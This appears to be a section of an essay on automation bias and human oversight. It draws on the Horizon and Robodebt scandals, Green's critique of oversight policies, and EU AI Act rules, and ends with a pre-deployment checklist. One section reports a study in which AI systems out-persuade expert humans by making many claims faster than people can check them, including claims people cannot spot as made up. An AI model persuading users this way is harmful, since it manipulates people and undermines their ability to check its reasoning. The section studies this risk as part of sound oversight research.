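### How abuse leads to misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. They observe that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Designers automate what they can, and the operator gets whatever remains, often a mix of watching the system and handling the cases it can't.

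Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. In his view, judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, so the staff's new task can be harder than their original job.

Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker 240 computer-made assessments to approve in an eight-hour day, or two minutes for each. Checking one properly takes ten minutes, so she can check 48. If she approves the other 192 unread and the program is wrong in 5% of cases, she approves about ten mistakes. If she distrusts the program and sends all 192 back for manual assessment, she delays about 182 correct ones. An auditor would record the first as misuse and the second as disuse, but neither shows carelessness, because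 the manager's quota left her no better choice. The pilots of the 737 MAX were in a worse position, since Boeing gave them final authority over a program it had not told them about.

### The Post Office and Horizon

An institution can also impose its trust in a system on people who have good evidence that the system is wrong. Around September 1999, the UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as a real loss and held the branch's postmaster responsible. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that many of these losses never happened and that bugs in Horizon had created the shortfalls. Some Fujitsu employees had known before the launch that the system could produce false figures.

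The Inquiry also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. Yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has left the evidence about who knew for later volumes. He said on 8 July that he was still some months away from finishing them (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

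Postmasters began complaining about false figures almost as soon as they had the system, and members of Parliament later took up their case. The Post Office rejected the complaints. From 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing.

The Inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on this data. By the middle of 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Some had paid small sums they never owed, while others had gone bankrupt or been imprisoned. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of these deaths but thinks there is a real possibility that they were connected to Horizon. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that 9,100 people have so far received more than £1.2 billion in compensation.

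Some outcomes would have seemed to confirm that Horizon was right. A person charged with both theft and false accounting could probably avoid immediate prison by pleading guilty to false accounting, and Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to do so. Postmasters whom the Post Office suspended and then reinstated usually accepted liability for the shortfall. Anyone who took these pleas and repayments as evidence that Horizon was accurate would have trusted it more after each false accusation.

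If real thefts are rarer than false shortfalls, most of the shortfalls a system reports will be false, even if it is right about nearly every branch. The Post Office's argument that Horizon was robust therefore did not show that a reported shortfall was likely to be real.

An independent expert could have settled much of this dispute years earlier by comparing each disputed shortfall with Fujitsu's records of known faults before the Post Office demanded payment or prosecuted. Instead, about 555 claimants had to sue. They won in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), two decades after the first branches got Horizon. According to the Law Gazette, the judge called the Post Office's approach "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

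### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government trusted a formula to help recover overpaid welfare from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which was neither accurate nor lawful as it was used, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and she would be asked to repay money she had been entitled to.

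Officials had used income averaging before. According to BTW Media, Robodebt changed the scale and made recipients responsible for finding the evidence, since they were expected to supply details of their past pay. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

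The government had warnings from its own officials and from recipients. The legal magazine LSJ reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services raised concerns that the plan would need a change in the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading. Tribunals then ruled against averaging in many individual cases. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019.

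The government could have sought a binding court ruling on the law as soon as the tribunals began to object. To test the formula, it could have compared a random sample of debts with payslips. If 20 debts out of 100 had proved false, the true rate would almost certainly have been above 10%, which is reason enough to stop sending letters. Instead, "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in the Commission's words as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Information Age lists financial hardship and death among the harms the Commission found.

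Horizon was accounting software with bugs, and Robodebt applied fixed rules to tax data. Neither was AI in the modern sense, so neither case shows how often a modern AI system makes mistakes. But in both cases, the institution treated the computer's output as proof and left the other person to disprove it, often without the necessary records. An agency could do the same with a fraud score from a machine-learning model. The accused person might find that score even harder to answer, because an expert can trace a bug in accounting software, but perhaps nobody can explain why a large model gave a particular claimant a high score.

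### Oversight in name only

Many laws try to prevent such harm by requiring a person to oversee the system. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But an official who only checked whether debts followed the scheme's rules would have approved each debt that did, because the rules were wrong. Accusations based on Horizon data passed through investigators, lawyers and courts, and the courts still convicted about 1,000 people.

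Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by having someone sign off on every result. Others give officials discretion to override the algorithm, or call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. Frequent overrides can be mistakes, though some official guidance treats them as a sign of genuine oversight. If an algorithm is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases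 and an official overrides ten, at least five of those overrides must be wrong.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if judges may not let it change any sentence. He adds that if the court didn't trust the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence that a judge would make it safe.

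Such rules also affect who gets the blame. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. They probably deserved some of the blame, but the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

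Postmasters were similarly blamed for Horizon's errors. Holding the people above them responsible has taken longer. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed under caution 13 of their 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it works when people have time, information and authority. The doctors in the German screening unit discussed each case in a meeting, could see the image itself, and had the sole right to recall a patient. They rightly overrode the program's low score for the woman with triple-negative cancer. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also thinks better training and design could help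 somewhat.

The reply is right about cases like these, but its conditions are hard to meet. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Information helps only if some of it comes from outside the system. A radiologist can check the system's output against the image, but an official who sees only a risk score and a summary has little to check the score against. Even perfect oversight wouldn't address Green's concern about systems that accurately do what nobody should do at all, such as expanding surveillance, because that is a conflict over goals.

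Green would therefore require agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then win public approval before using the algorithm. This process would delay good systems as well as bad ones, so he reserves it for high-stakes decisions.

### Making a system seem more reliable than it is

Designers can encourage people to rely on a system without ordering them to. A human name, fluent and confident wording, or a habit of agreeing with the user (sycophancy) could raise trust without making the system more accurate. Human names and faces made no significant difference in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, but misleading confidence labels swayed people in an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. Green cites research in which explanations that had nothing to do with how an algorithm worked increased people's trust in it.

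A system can also argue for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

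The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Random members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could win £1,000. After debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not significant.

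The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very poor at sensing when their partner was making things up, and they had little chance to check. Checking 37 claims at 30 seconds each would take more than 18 minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14.

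In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

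None of these experiments involved a joint decision. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion doesn't count as over-reliance, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, which a hospital would presumably not do. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI, so the results don't measure how much they trusted AI. Unlike the participants, a doctor can examine the patient and ask colleagues, and she is accountable for mistakes.

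An AI system that makes claims faster than its user can check them could persuade its user in a disagreement even when it is wrong. Shorter advice might reduce that risk, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured only whether it was less persuasive and did not test whether it would improve people's decisions.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of. For most uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems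 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules cover information and authority better than time. Article 14 sets no minimum review time per case and doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must be able to catch. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. Green reports that the bias persists even after people are explicitly told to check a system's output.

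The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The duties would probably not cover software like Horizon or Robodebt, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

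### Questions to ask before deployment

Someone outside the project should put these questions to the managers who want to use a system, and ask for evidence with each answer.

1. **What work will people have left, and how long does it take to do properly?** If the schedule allows less time than that, staff will have to accept or reject some results unseen.
2. **What can overseers see that doesn't come from the system?** Without independent evidence, they can only check whether its output looks plausible.
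3. **In a trial, how many wrong results did overseers catch, and how many right ones did they overturn?** A high rate of overrides is no substitute for these two figures.
4. **Does the interface help people tell right advice from wrong?** Managers can test a feature by showing the same advice with and without it. If people accept more wrong advice with the feature and no more right advice, it should go.
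5. **When someone disputes a result, who has to prove what, and who holds the records?** The Robodebt commission recommended a clear path to review, a plain explanation of the process, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them.
6. **Who will hear about known faults?** Anyone facing a penalty based on the system's output should be among them, and the penalty should wait until someone has ruled out those faults.
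7. **What result would make managers switch the system off, and who can order it?** They should write down the answer before launch, when they have less to lose by admitting a mistake.
8. **Who pays when the system is wrong?** If only its users or the public pay, managers have little reason to look for errors, so somebody else needs the power and the budget to do it.
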